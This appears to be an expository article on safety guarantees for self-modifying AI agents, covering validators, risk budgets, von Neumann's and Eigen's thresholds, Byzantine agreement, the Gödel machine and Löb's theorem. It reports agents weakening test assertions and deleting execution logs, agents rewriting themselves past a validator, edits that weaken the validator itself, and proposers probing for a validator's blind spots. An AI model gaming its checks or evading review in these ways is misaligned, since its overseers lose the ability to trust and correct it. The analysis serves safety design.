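# Threshold theorems for the safety of self-modifying systems

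## Self-modifying agents, validators and the form of a threshold theorem

A self-modifying agent is a system that can change the code, parameters or tools that determine its own later behaviour. Computer scientists discussed such systems long before anyone could build a useful one, and most of the practical work is very recent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, of which 74% appeared in 2026.

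Self-modification makes safety testing harder because an agent that rewrites itself is no longer the agent that was tested. The usual safeguard is a validator (also called a gate, verifier or certifier), a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed change before it takes effect. The most useful result about how much a validator can guarantee over a long series of changes would be a threshold theorem, which guarantees a property whenever a stated quantity lies on one side of a stated value. John von Neumann proved the classic example in the 1950s, for circuits whose parts fail at random. For a self-modifying agent, the theorem would set limits on certain quantities and guarantee that an agent within those limits keeps to its safety constraint through every rewrite. A safety constraint is a fixed condition that every version of the agent must satisfy, such as never sending data outside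 a given network.

### The self-modification loop

Many current systems rewrite only the agent's harness, meaning the prompts, code, tools and orchestration around a fixed language model. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system. One configuration file sets the agent's instructions, tools, helper agents and rules, such as a limit on tool use. In each round, the agent attempts a set of benchmark tasks, and an analysis step groups its failures by cause. The same language model then acts as proposer, reading these groups and writing several edits, each a proposed change by the agent to itself. The validator runs each edited harness on the tasks whose failures the proposer saw and on a held-out set that the proposer never sees. It accepts an edit only if neither pass count falls and at least one rises. The system merges the accepted edits into the file, and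 the resulting agent, the successor, proposes the next round's edits.

The edits are small. With the model MiniMax M2.5, one accepted edit switched on a dormant rule that makes the harness insert an instruction after 50 tool messages, telling the model to stop repeating the failed path and take the smallest remaining step. Three such edits raised the model's pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, from 42.2% to 53.9%, and pass rates rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark in the study. But this validator measures competence, not safety, so it would accept an edit that raised the pass rate through a dangerous shortcut. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that higher-stakes changes would need a stronger gate than a pass rate that does not fall.

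### Edit space and action space

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, describe such systems as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent works on a task, turn by turn, in its environment. In the outer loop, the system diagnoses failures, proposes edits, validates them and deploys those that pass. The outer loop has an edit space, which is the set of edits the proposer can put forward, and the inner loop has an action space, which is the set of things the agent can do to the world outside itself.

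*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines the distinction formally. A policy is a rule that maps everything observed so far to a choice. At every time step, the agent chooses a world action and the name of the policy that will make the next choice. An agent that always names its current policy does not modify itself. If only one name is available, the agent is an ordinary one that cannot change itself. Even if the names are all computer programs, some policies have no name, because there are always more policies than names. A standard learning algorithm whose behaviour changes with experience does not modify itself in this sense, since it follows one policy throughout.

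The distinction between edits and world actions matters because a validator inspects edits, while a safety constraint usually concerns what happens in the world. Edits and world actions can also affect each other. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that a new tool or a wider permission changes what the agent can do and where, so an edit can enlarge the set of world actions. The formal model keeps that set fixed, so anyone who applies a theorem from the model to a real harness has to include in the set everything that any reachable successor could do, including with tools not yet added.

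Conversely, a world action can work as an edit. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent that submits its moves as text. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function, the measure it maximises, with the constant 1. The agent thus rewrites itself through its ordinary output channel, without any validator checking the change.

### The induction behind the guarantees

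Nearly every positive result about safe self-modification rests on the same short induction. Suppose the initial agent satisfies the safety constraint and the validator is sound, meaning it never accepts an edit that breaks the condition it checks. If version n is safe and the validator rejects the next edit, version n stays in place. If the validator accepts the edit, version n+1 satisfies the constraint by soundness. So every version is safe, for any number of edits and whatever the proposer's skill or intentions.

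The argument does not need the validator to be complete, so the validator may reject some edits that meet the condition. A validator that rejects every edit is still sound, which is why Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, requires both limited total risk and unlimited accepted improvements.

It does need several other things, and they are easy to lose in practice:

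- Every change must pass through the validator. The chess agent's command violates this.
- The successor that the system installs must be the one that the validator checked. The published algorithm of *Self-Harness* tests accepted edits one by one and then merges them, and two edits that are harmless apart can do harm together.
- The condition must be absolute. A rule that compares each successor only with its predecessor lets small losses add up. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, prove the matching bound: if each later edit may raise the error on an old task by some allowance, the total rise can be as large as the sum of the allowances.
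- The validator and the condition must stay the same from one edit to the next.

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes one engineer's attempt to meet these demands in a research agent of the same name. The agent may edit its prompts, tools, skills and notes, but it cannot write to a kernel that holds the scoring programs, the private test data and the acceptance rule. Parts like these, which the argument assumes the agent cannot change, form the trusted base. The kernel rejects an edit that touches more than 12 files, lowers either of two scores by more than 0.03, or raises running costs by more than half. It holds any gain above 0.3 for human review. The tolerance of 0.03 allows for noise, but it is a relative rule of the kind just described, and on its own it would let ten successive edits lower a score by a total of 0.3. The kernel has had little use so far. The system tried once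 to adopt a playbook it had written for itself, and the kernel rejected it on cost.

The induction does not cover an agent that can write to its own trusted base. Shah and Kathrotia report that agents have weakened test assertions and deleted execution logs when grading scripts and logs were in folders they could write to. Deliberate changes to the validator also fall outside the induction. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) observes that when the mechanism that selects successors is itself revised, guarantees established for the old mechanism must be checked again. The main distinction in Chen and colleagues' survey is between bounded refinement against a fixed external evaluator, which is the only case the simple induction covers, and open-ended improvement that also alters the evaluator.

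### A validator that sometimes errs

Real validators make mistakes. The false acceptance rate is the probability that the validator accepts an edit, given that the edit is unsafe. The risk from each proposed edit is this rate multiplied by the share of proposed edits that are unsafe. If one proposal in ten is unsafe and the validator passes one unsafe edit in a hundred, each proposed edit carries a risk of 0.001.

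A 0.1% risk of failure per edit becomes large over many edits. If the risks are independent, the chance of no failure in 1,000 edits is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 0.37. The chance falls below one half at the 693rd edit.

Independence is a strong assumption here, because the same validator checks every edit and each successor proposes the next one. Without it, a risk of 0.001 per edit is compatible with very different chances of failure over 1,000 edits. If all the risk comes from a single flaw that the validator has with probability 0.001 and that every edit would trigger, the chance of failure is 0.001. If exactly one of the 1,000 edits is fatal and each is equally likely to be the fatal one, failure is certain.

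The union bound avoids this problem. It states that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities. The sum counts overlapping failures more than once, so it can overstate the true probability but never understate it, however the failures depend on one another. For an endless series of edits, the bound is useful only if the risks have a small sum. A standard choice gives edit n a risk of 0.05 · 6/(π²n²). Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, these risks add up to 0.05, and the chance of ever failing is at most 5%.

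| Number of edits | Chance of no failure: risk 0.001 each, independent | Guaranteed minimum: risk 0.001 each, union bound | Guaranteed minimum: shrinking risks, union bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.953 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.900 | 0.950 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.950 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0 | 0.950 |

The shrinking schedule is worse at first, because the first edit alone uses 61% of the total permitted risk. Its later drawback is how little risk it permits per edit, about 3 in 100 million by the thousandth.

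Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, use this reasoning in a theorem about agents that validate their edits by statistical tests. The system sets an error level for each test before that test's data arrive, and the levels must sum to no more than the risk budget, the total probability of failure allowed over the whole sequence. If each test respects its own level given everything that happened earlier, the union bound keeps the total probability of failure within the budget, even if the tests are not independent. Rejected and interrupted attempts count as tests, so a restart must not set the count back to 1. A failure in this theorem is the adoption of a change that does not improve a chosen score, which is much milder than a safety violation. The same proof would work for unsafe edits, but only if someone could build a test for them with a known error level.

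The same study shows how quickly errors accumulate without a budget. In each of 2,000 simulated runs, an agent spent 40 rounds tuning a numerical integration routine and adopted any setting that looked better on eight sampled tasks. At one accuracy tolerance, 76.5% of the runs adopted at least one change that was not an improvement. If rounds were independent, an error risk of about 3.6% per round would produce that figure.

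### Three kinds of threshold

The word "threshold" covers results of quite different shapes, and much confusion follows from mixing them.

One kind of threshold is a critical error rate, below which a correction process can keep up with new errors. Von Neumann's theorem has this form. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, cites a related result from learning theory about a model whose deployment shifts the data on which it is then retrained. Let ε measure how strongly a change in the model shifts the data, and let γ and β describe how sharply curved and how smooth the loss function is. Each retraining multiplies the distance to a stable point by at most εβ/γ. If ε is below γ/β, that factor is below 1 and the process converges. At a factor of 0.9, the distance shrinks to a tenth of its initial value within 22 rounds. No larger limit on ε would ensure convergence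 in general. Convergence does not imply safety, and Sengupta leaves open whether guarantees of this kind still hold when an agent generates its own data and evaluations.

A finite risk budget requires the risks over all edits to add up to a finite total, so no single error rate is critical. It may not be enough for the risks to tend to zero. If edit n carries an independent risk of 1/(n+1), the chance of surviving N edits is 1/(N+1), which goes to zero as N grows. If the risk is 1/(n+1)² instead, the chance never drops below one half.

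Another kind of threshold theorem sets an if-and-only-if boundary on the edit space and involves no probability. It states that a validator with certain properties exists exactly when the edit space belongs to a certain class, so any extension beyond the class destroys the guarantee. Everitt and colleagues have a result with the same logical form, but its condition applies to the agent rather than the edit space. They conclude that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its edits and judges the future by its current utility function.

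### Reversible and irreversible failure

Which kind of threshold is available depends on whether the system can recover from a failure. Suppose it cannot, and suppose that each edit, given that nothing has gone wrong so far, carries a risk of at least ε. The chance of surviving N edits is then at most (1−ε) to the power N, and this goes to zero for every positive ε. A risk of one in a million only postpones the outcome: the bound on survival is about 0.37 after a million edits and 0.00005 after ten million. So no critical error rate above zero can exist for irreversible failures in an endless series of edits. What remains is a risk budget, with risks that shrink fast enough, or a validator with no error at all. (The condition "given that nothing has gone wrong so far" matters. The single hidden flaw described earlier does not meet it, because each edit survived is evidence that the flaw is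 absent.)

The long-run outcome is different when an unsafe agent can recover. Suppose a safe agent becomes unsafe with probability 0.001 per round, and an independent repair process restores an unsafe one with probability 0.5 per round. Failures recur forever, but in the long run the agent is unsafe in only about 0.2% of rounds. A critical error rate makes sense in this setting because the theorem only has to bound the amount of error present at any time, not exclude error altogether.

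Restoring an earlier version of an agent does not undo what the agent has already done in the world. This limits the apparent advantage of software, where a system can store every version of an agent and return to an earlier one, as the Infinity Machine does. Wu and colleagues note that a team can often restore a checkpoint but cannot recover the resources already spent. They therefore control the probability of making any wrong adoption, whereas many statistical methods control only the proportion of adoptions that are wrong.

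In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) note that one successful path is enough to prove an attack, but proof of recovery has to cover every place where the bad influence might become active again, including notes, skills and rules that the agent derived from it. They reviewed several hundred papers and found little evidence on whether this derived material can be repaired, or whether a repaired agent stays repaired once it resumes modifying itself.

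## The original threshold theorems: reliable computation from unreliable parts

In a long computation, each part passes its errors on to the next, so even a small error rate can ruin the result. Von Neumann (1952), in lectures published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, worked out when a designer can prevent this by wiring the parts differently. He considered circuits of gates, each of which takes in a few bits and outputs one. With probability ε, a gate outputs the wrong bit.

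Without correction, even a one-bit memory becomes unreliable over time. Suppose a gate feeds its bit back to itself once per cycle and flips it by mistake with probability ε. Each cycle multiplies the bit's advantage over a coin toss (the probability that it is right, minus one half) by 1−2ε. With ε = 0.01, a bit that starts out right has only a 0.57 probability of being right after 100 cycles. In later work on the same problem, Gács (1986) wrote that stored information decays and needs active maintenance.

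### The majority gate

Von Neumann's remedy is to run three copies of a circuit and feed their outputs to a majority gate, which puts out whichever value at least two of its inputs carry. If each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, at least two are wrong with probability

3p²(1−p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

The majority gate itself misfires with probability ε. Its output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate misfires. The new error rate is therefore

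p′ = (1−ε)(3p²−2p³) + ε(1−3p²+2p³) = ε + (1−2ε)(3p²−2p³).

If the designer triplicates the whole arrangement and votes again, p′ takes the place of p. The long-run error rate is the value at which this repeated calculation settles, so it must satisfy p′ = p. One solution is always 1/2, where the output is no better than a coin toss. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, has a quick way to find the others. Dividing p′ − p by 1 − 2p leaves

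(1−2ε)p² − (1−2ε)p + ε,

which has two distinct real roots only if (1−2ε)² > 4ε(1−2ε), that is, if ε < 1/6. Below 1/6, every starting value under 1/2 leads to the smaller root, ½(1 − √((1−6ε)/(1−2ε))). At 1/6 or above, every starting value leads to 1/2.

| Rounds of voting | Error rate with ε = 0.01, starting from 0.2 | Error rate with ε = 0.2, starting from 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.010 |
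| 1 | 0.112 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.044 | 0.263 |
| 3 | 0.0155 | 0.302 |
| 5 | 0.0103 | 0.354 |
| 10 | 0.0103 | 0.421 |
| Limit | 0.0103 | 0.5 |

A circuit that begins with a 20% error rate recovers within five rounds of voting if its gates are good, but voting with bad gates destroys a signal that was 99% reliable. Gates just below the threshold don't help much either, since at ε = 0.15 the error rate settles at 31%.

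Von Neumann states two conditions for this calculation. The errors in the three inputs must be independent, and the inputs must all carry the same value when nothing has gone wrong. Without these conditions, he can guarantee only that the output error is at most ε + 3p. This bound is always larger than p, so the guarantee gets worse with every layer.

### From restoring a bit to computing with it

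A gate that votes on three copies of one bit computes nothing new. Computing gates combine inputs that may differ even without errors, so they violate the second condition and can triple the error. Von Neumann therefore alternates computing gates with voting gates, which must correct the added error. This lowers the permitted misfire rate from 1/6 to 0.0073. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) calls these two limits the denoising threshold and the computation threshold. Von Neumann notes that more rounds of voting would raise the 0.0073 limit, whereas 1/6 is a hard limit for triplication.

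The construction also needs roughly three times as many gates for each extra layer of computing, so a chain of 20 operations takes about 3.5 billion. Von Neumann calls it impractical and offers a second design, multiplexing, in which a bundle of many lines carries each bit. A bundle counts as 1 if nearly all its lines carry 1. Between computing steps, a restoring stage shuffles the lines, because lines from the same gate share its errors, and then takes majorities of three. A single output line can never be more reliable than the last gate before it, but a bundle can, and a large enough bundle makes the final error as small as the designer likes.

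Sun extends the calculation from three-input voting to larger majority gates and finds thresholds of 0.233 for five inputs and 0.271 for seven, rising towards 1/2 with more inputs. Sun also describes a limit from Evans and Schulman that applies to every circuit design. A gate with misfire rate ε passes on at most a fraction (1−2ε)² of the information that reaches it. If gates have k inputs, each layer can multiply the number of paths for information by up to k, but the extra paths cannot make up for the loss when k(1−2ε)² is 1 or less. For k = 3, this rules out reliable large-scale computation when ε is above about 0.211. For formulas, which are circuits where each gate feeds only one other, Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, credits Hajek and Weller with showing that the exact three-input threshold is von Neumann's 1/6.

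### Concatenated codes

Ordinary digital hardware is now so reliable that people rarely discuss its threshold theorems, as nLab's *error threshold theorem* (2025) observes. Quantum computers revived the subject because their gates are still noisy. The same page credits the quantum proofs to Knill, Laflamme and Zurek (1998) and to Aharonov and Ben-Or (2008).

IBM's *Threshold theorem* sketches the proof with a code that spreads each quantum bit over a block of seven and can correct any single error in a block. Let p be the probability of an error at each location in the circuit. A block fails only if it has at least two errors, so the error rate of the protected computation is at most Cp². The constant C is roughly the number of ways two errors can coincide. It depends on the code and its circuitry but not on the length of the computation. If p is below 1/C, then Cp² is less than p, so the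 code reduces the error rate.

The next step is concatenation, which means treating the protected circuit as an ordinary circuit and protecting it again. Putting Cp² in place of p gives C(Cp²)² = (Cp)³p, and a third level gives (Cp)⁷p. After k levels the error rate is at most

(Cp)^(2^k−1) · p.

Suppose C = 100, so that the threshold is 0.01. If p = 0.001, the bound falls to 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ over four levels. If p = 0.02, it rises to 0.04 and 0.16, then exceeds 1 at the third level, where it no longer limits the probability of error. Each level multiplies the size of the circuit by at most a fixed factor, so the circuit grows far more slowly than the error shrinks. For the best current codes, IBM puts the estimated threshold at 0.1% to 1%.

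Concatenation would be an ideal way to meet a risk budget if a validator's error rate behaved like p does here, with each extra layer of checking squaring it. The shrinking schedule that keeps total risk at 5% allows edit n a risk of about 0.03/n². With the numbers above, three levels would meet that schedule for the first 17,000 edits and four levels for the first 170 million. IBM notes that even in the quantum case, the errors that survive one level may not follow the noise model assumed at the start. A rigorous proof has to allow for this, and some versions of the theorem tolerate some correlation.

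### Eigen's threshold for copying

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen published a limit on how much hereditary information can survive repeated copying. Velten, Pinheiro and Castro e Silva (2024), in *Extended error threshold mechanism in quasispecies theory via population dynamics*, derive it in a few lines. An organism carries L digits of information, leaves σ offspring and dies. Copying gets each digit wrong with probability p, and in the simplest version one wrong digit kills the offspring. Each organism then leaves σ(1−p)^L survivors on average, and the population grows only if this number exceeds 1. For small p, that means roughly

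L < ln σ / p.

With p = 0.01 and two offspring, the formula puts the limit at 69.3 digits. Under the exact condition, which is slightly stricter, a population with 68 digits grows by about 1% per generation, while one with 69 digits shrinks by 0.03%, which matches the very slow decline in the simulation by Velten and colleagues. If offspring survive one wrong digit but not two, the exact condition raises the limit to 167 digits. RNA viruses seem to live close to their limit. They have no proofreading and miscopy about one digit in 10,000 (Antoneli, Bosco and colleagues, 2018, *Virus Replication as a Phenotypic Version of Polynucleotide Evolution*), and their genomes are about 10,000 digits long.

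These figures are averages, and a small population can die out by bad luck. Antoneli and colleagues build on an older model that includes chance. In that model, an organism with 50 digits, exactly two offspring and p = 0.01 is well inside the limit, but a lineage that starts from one such organism still dies out with probability 0.43.

Chance matters for self-modifying agents because most of them have a single successor at a time. In that case σ = 1, so ln σ is zero and no positive error rate is below the threshold. This restates the earlier result about irreversible failures. A developer could raise σ by running many variants and discarding the bad ones. Faulty copies die on their own in Eigen's model, but the developer would need a mechanism that discards variants for breaking the safety constraint.

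### Byzantine agreement

Around 1980 the computer scientists Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport studied faults that, unlike random noise, might be deliberate attempts to defeat the corrector. In their problem, several parties exchange messages to settle on one decision, and up to f of them may do anything, including telling different lies to different parties. The honest parties can always reach agreement if there are at least 3f+1 parties in total. With fewer, no procedure works in every case unless the messages carry signatures that nobody can forge.

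Three parties with one liar show why. Suppose a validator sends its verdict on an edit to two servers, which tell each other what they received before installing anything. The first server receives "accept" from the validator, but the second server reports that it received "reject". Either the second server is lying or the validator sent two different verdicts, and the first server cannot tell which. If the validator is honest, the first server should accept, so it must also accept when the validator is lying, because its evidence is the same. By the same reasoning, an honest second server that received "reject" must reject. So when the validator is the liar, the two honest servers end up running different agents. Adding a third server solves the problem, because each server can then take the majority of three reports.

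Agreement does not guarantee correctness. If all the honest parties start with the same verdict, the procedure preserves that verdict even when it is wrong.

### Whether the premises survive when the corrector can be edited

| Result | Condition | Premise about faults | What counts as correct | What does the correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority gates (von Neumann) | ε < 1/6 | Random, independent, constant rate | The value all copies should share | Fixed wiring and voting rule |
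| Concatenated codes (IBM) | p < 1/C | Random, limited correlation | The encoded state | Fixed code and circuitry |
| Eigen's threshold (Velten and colleagues) | L < ln σ / p | Random, independent for each digit | The parent's sequence | Death of faulty copies |
| Byzantine agreement | At least 3f+1 parties | At most f faulty parties, which may aim and conspire | The verdict that honest parties share | Fixed list of parties and fixed procedure |

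All four results assume a fixed correction procedure. In a self-modifying system, this premise fails unless the corrector belongs to the trusted base. Von Neumann's theorem covers an unreliable corrector in the sense that his majority gates misfire, but a misfire is temporary. At the next operation the gate is still wired to the same three inputs and is right again with probability 1−ε. An edit, however, can change the correction procedure itself. Suppose three validators each accept an unsafe edit with probability 0.1, independently, and two of them must accept for the edit to pass. The combined false acceptance rate is 0.028. If an accepted edit changes the rule so that one acceptance is enough, the rate rises to 0.271 and stays there, and the system will use the weakened rule to judge the next edit to that rule. Whether error then grows or shrinks depends on how the agent judges its own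 modifications.

The assumption that failures are independent was doubtful even for circuits. Von Neumann calls a constant ε unrealistic because the true error rate may vary with the inputs, the system's history and the part. He also warns that in circuits with feedback, it can happen that "the machine remembers its mistakes, so to speak, and thereafter perpetuates them". Self-modification is feedback of this kind, because each successor inherits errors from the last edit. Shared flaws weaken majority voting. If 5% of unsafe edits exploit a weakness common to all three validators, while each validator's overall error rate remains 0.1, the majority accepts about 5.8% of unsafe edits. This is about double the rate for independent validators, and adding more validators with the same weakness cannot bring it below 5%. Validators could remain independent in a self-modifying system if different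 teams built them on different models and the agent could not write to any of them. If they share an editable prompt or library, one edit can affect them all. Experiments are needed to measure how much redundancy real agents keep.

The premise of a known correct state is doubtful for a different reason. Three copies of a bit should agree, so a disagreement reveals an error, but a successor is supposed to differ from its predecessor. If three proposers write three different improvements, there is no majority to restore. Voting can bring back the old version, but it cannot show that a new one is safe. It is better suited to deciding whether an edit satisfies the safety constraint. If the constraint is stated precisely enough, that question has a single right answer, and several validators can sensibly vote on it.

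A proposer that searches through many edits can also hit the corrector's weak points, even if it isn't hostile. If a validator passes each unsafe edit with probability 0.01 and the proposer submits 100 unsafe variants, at least one gets through with probability 0.63, assuming independence. A proposer that learns from rejections will do better. The error bounds for concatenated codes depend heavily on noise being random. In the example above, four levels reduce the bound to 10⁻¹⁸ only because random errors almost never land in a pattern that defeats the code. Each level fails when two blocks below it fail, so 16 errors in the right places can be enough to defeat it.

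Byzantine agreement allows faults to be deliberate but strictly limits their number. Four validators can tolerate one that the agent has corrupted in any way, but not two. The theorem no longer applies if an edit alters a component that two of the four share, or changes the list of validators. I expect this to be the most useful of the four results in practice, because an engineer can check that the agent can write to at most one of the machines, but usually can't check that the validators' errors are independent.

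### The dispute over error correction for AI goals

AI safety writers on the forum LessWrong have debated whether error-correcting codes could keep an AI's goals intact over very long periods. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future of AI, wrote that self-replicating space probes could still carry out their makers' directives after an immense journey. He argued that digital machines mutate far less than living things because they can compare redundant copies and use error-correcting codes. Remmelt, drawing on arguments by Forrest Landry, objected that this cannot work for an AI that keeps learning new code. Shulman replied that the objection overstated the role of the codes. He said they keep the same program available to evaluate later changes, but "don't cover all changes that could derive from learning", and that those changes might be stable for other reasons.

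Shulman's case is very strong on the narrow question of storage. If each bit of a one-terabyte program flips with probability one in ten billion per day, a single copy will undergo about 290 billion flips in a million years. If we instead keep five copies and reset every bit to the majority value once a day, a bit is lost only when at least three of its five copies flip on the same day. The chance of losing any bit of the terabyte in a million years is then about 3 in 100 million. This assumes independent flips, working hardware and a voting procedure that nobody edits, all of which are reasonable for an archive. The preserved program could serve as the unchanging validator that the induction behind safe self-modification requires.

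The best counterargument is that preserving the stored bits does not ensure that what they do is safe. An error-correcting code detects errors by comparing a copy with the original, so it cannot check newly learned code, which has no original. Even unchanged code can behave unsafely, with no flipped bit to detect, in a situation its designers never considered. Landry adds that a preserved directive may be too small to control the much larger system around it, and that the system may fail to recognise the condition that should trigger the directive. Remmelt also argues that designs that mutate freely might spread faster than those that use resources to check themselves.

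Remmelt concludes from this that no kind or combination of error correction can ensure the long-term safety of advanced AI. The argument is that every alignment method detects and corrects deviations from some reference, and so is subject to the limits of error correction. This does not follow, because a limit on one correction scheme need not apply to another. Von Neumann, for example, overcame the limit set by the last gate's reliability by replacing single lines with bundles. A validator also does not have to predict every effect of an edit, because a sound validator can reject whatever it cannot verify. No theorem in the exchange rules out these options.

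Both sides accept that error-correcting codes can preserve bits but do not guarantee anything about what an AI learns. They disagree about whether a fixed evaluator could judge programs and situations that its makers did not foresee. Redundancy does not affect this, because if a validator misjudges a new kind of edit, five perfect copies of it will all make the same mistake.

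## Proof as the validator: the Gödel machine and Löb's theorem

A validator that requires a mathematical proof can evaluate kinds of edits that its designers never thought of. It is sound if its axioms are true and its rules of inference are valid, because everything it proves is then true. The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes it as a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

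### How the Gödel machine decides to rewrite itself

The initial software runs two routines side by side. One is an ordinary problem solver, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm, which acts on the world. The other searches for proofs from axioms the designer supplies.

| Axioms about | What they state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the memory | The instruction pointer rises by 1 unless there is a jump |
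| Reward | What inputs are worth and what computing costs | Total reward rises by 3 when two particular input bits are both 1 |
| Environment | How the outside world may react | Its reactions follow some unknown but computable probability distribution |
| Uncertainty | The usual rules of arithmetic and probability | These allow theorems such as "this input will arrive within 15,597 steps with probability above 0.998" |
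| Initial state | The machine's own starting code, bit by bit | Bits 7 to 9 of the memory start as 010 |
| Utility | What the machine maximises | Expected total reward over its remaining lifetime |

The initial-state axioms let the machine reason about itself. This isn't circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.

The searcher runs short programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs, because listing proofs in order of length would take too long. A technique can add to a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as "insert this axiom" or "apply this rule to those two theorems", so it cannot add an invalid step. The searcher works in rounds. Each technique has a probability P that falls with its length, and in round i it runs for up to 2^i · P steps. Suppose a useful technique consists of 20 binary instructions, which gives it a probability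 of about one in a million, and needs 1,000 steps to write its proof. It finishes in round 30, by which time the whole search has used at most about two billion steps. Each extra instruction doubles that figure.

Besides a proof, a technique writes a candidate for the new code. The searcher is looking for a proof of one particular statement about this candidate, the target theorem:

u(state at time t₁, with the switch on) > u(state at time t₁, with the switch off).

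Here u is the expected utility from that state onwards. If the switch is on, the candidate takes control; otherwise the old software keeps running and looking for other rewrites. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking takes time, and the machine cancels the switch if it cannot be ready by then.

To prove the target theorem, the machine needs an upper limit on what the old software could still achieve. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine that earns reward by pressing a lever, but its initial software begins with a long unrewarded set-up phase. Suppose each press takes one step and earns 1, a million steps remain, and the candidate rewrite needs 100 steps before it starts pressing. Switching is then worth 999,900. If the machine can also prove that its old software will neither press the lever nor find another rewrite for at least 1,000 steps, then not switching is worth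 at most 999,000. Because this is less than 999,900, the proof is complete and the machine switches.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem explicitly assumes that the utility function can be formalised and that the axioms are consistent. It concludes that for any rewrite the machine carries out, starting it now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. The proof is very short because the right-hand side of the target theorem already includes every rewrite that the old software might find later. If one of them were worth waiting for, the inequality would be false.

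"Optimal" therefore means that switching to the new program now is better than waiting, given this searcher and these axioms. There may be a far better program that the machine never adopts, because it has to ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove.

This conclusion requires the axioms to be true of the machine and its world, not just consistent. Consistent axioms can still be false. For example, a machine whose hardware axioms describe a different chip could prove a target theorem and lose utility by acting on it.

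Consistency is enough for one important kind of statement, though. An example is the claim that a certain program never writes to a forbidden address. If the claim is false, some finite run of the program contains the violation, and a theory that correctly describes each step of the program can prove that the violation occurs. If the theory also proved the claim, it would contradict itself, so a consistent theory of this sort can prove the claim only if it is true. Claims about expected utility over a long future are usually different, because no finite run refutes them.

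Schmidhuber also concedes that physical hardware makes errors, so a realistic Gödel machine would prove only that statements hold with a certain probability. Proof can remove errors of judgement, but hardware errors still leave a nonzero false acceptance rate.

The Gödel machine has no trusted base in its software, because even the validator can be edited. To protect the system, the old validator must prove the value of the new one. Schmidhuber considers the objection that a sound first rewrite might be followed by a destructive one. He answers that the first proof already covers later rewrites, because it concerns everything that follows from switching.

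The proof covers only utility, so it doesn't protect anything the utility function omits. The machine can't replace its utility function with one that predicts rewards that won't arrive, because it would have to prove the replacement useful under the current function. But suppose the software includes a routine that keeps a log for human reviewers. The log uses computing time and earns no reward, so a proof that deleting it is useful may be easy to find. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed target theorem with ≥ in place of >, which would let the machine delete the log even if keeping it didn't reduce utility.

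A designer who wants a safety constraint therefore has to write it into the formal system. Adding it as an axiom, such as "no data leaves the network", would be a mistake, because the machine would then assume the constraint holds when judging edits. A penalty in the utility function makes violations count against an edit, but the machine will still accept a higher risk of violation for enough reward. If a rewrite adds 10 to expected reward and 0.001 to the probability of a violation, the machine adopts it whenever the penalty is below 10,000. A stricter method is to add to the target theorem the condition that no later state violates the constraint.

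With that clause and true axioms, the machine is a sound validator for the constraint. But the candidate may be another proof searcher, which will act on its own proofs and rewrite itself. The old software then has to prove in advance that all those actions and rewrites will be safe.

### Löb's theorem and successors that act on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) examined this situation in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very like itself, with the same goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward way to formalise such an agent fails because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955.

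Suppose agent A guards a company's network. It sends a file to an address only if a theory T, ordinary arithmetic plus some axioms about the network, proves that the address is inside it. An edit would replace A with B, which uses the same theory and rule but searches for proofs faster.

To approve B, agent A has to prove in T that whenever B sends a file to an address x, that address is inside. From B's code, A can prove that B sends a file to x only after finding a proof in T that x is inside. The missing step is

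if T proves "x is inside", then x is inside.

Löb's theorem says that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T proves φ. Let x be the address of a competitor's server. If A could complete the missing step for x, then T would prove that x is inside the network, and both agents would send files there. So if T is sound, A cannot finish the proof that B is safe.

A may know that the server is outside, and T may prove it. But T cannot prove that it will never also prove the opposite. Such a proof would show that T is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

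To prove Löb's theorem, write □φ for "T proves φ" and assume that T proves □φ → φ. Gödel's method of building sentences that refer to themselves yields a sentence L that means "if T proves this sentence, then φ". In symbols, T proves that L is equivalent to □L → φ.

1. Since T proves that L implies □L → φ, it also proves that if □L, then □(□L → φ).
2. Whenever T proves a sentence, it can check the proof, so T proves □L → □□L. Together with step 1, this gives □L → □φ.
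3. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. So T proves □L → φ.
4. But □L → φ is equivalent to L. So T proves L, and by checking that proof it also proves □L.
5. From steps 3 and 4, T proves φ.

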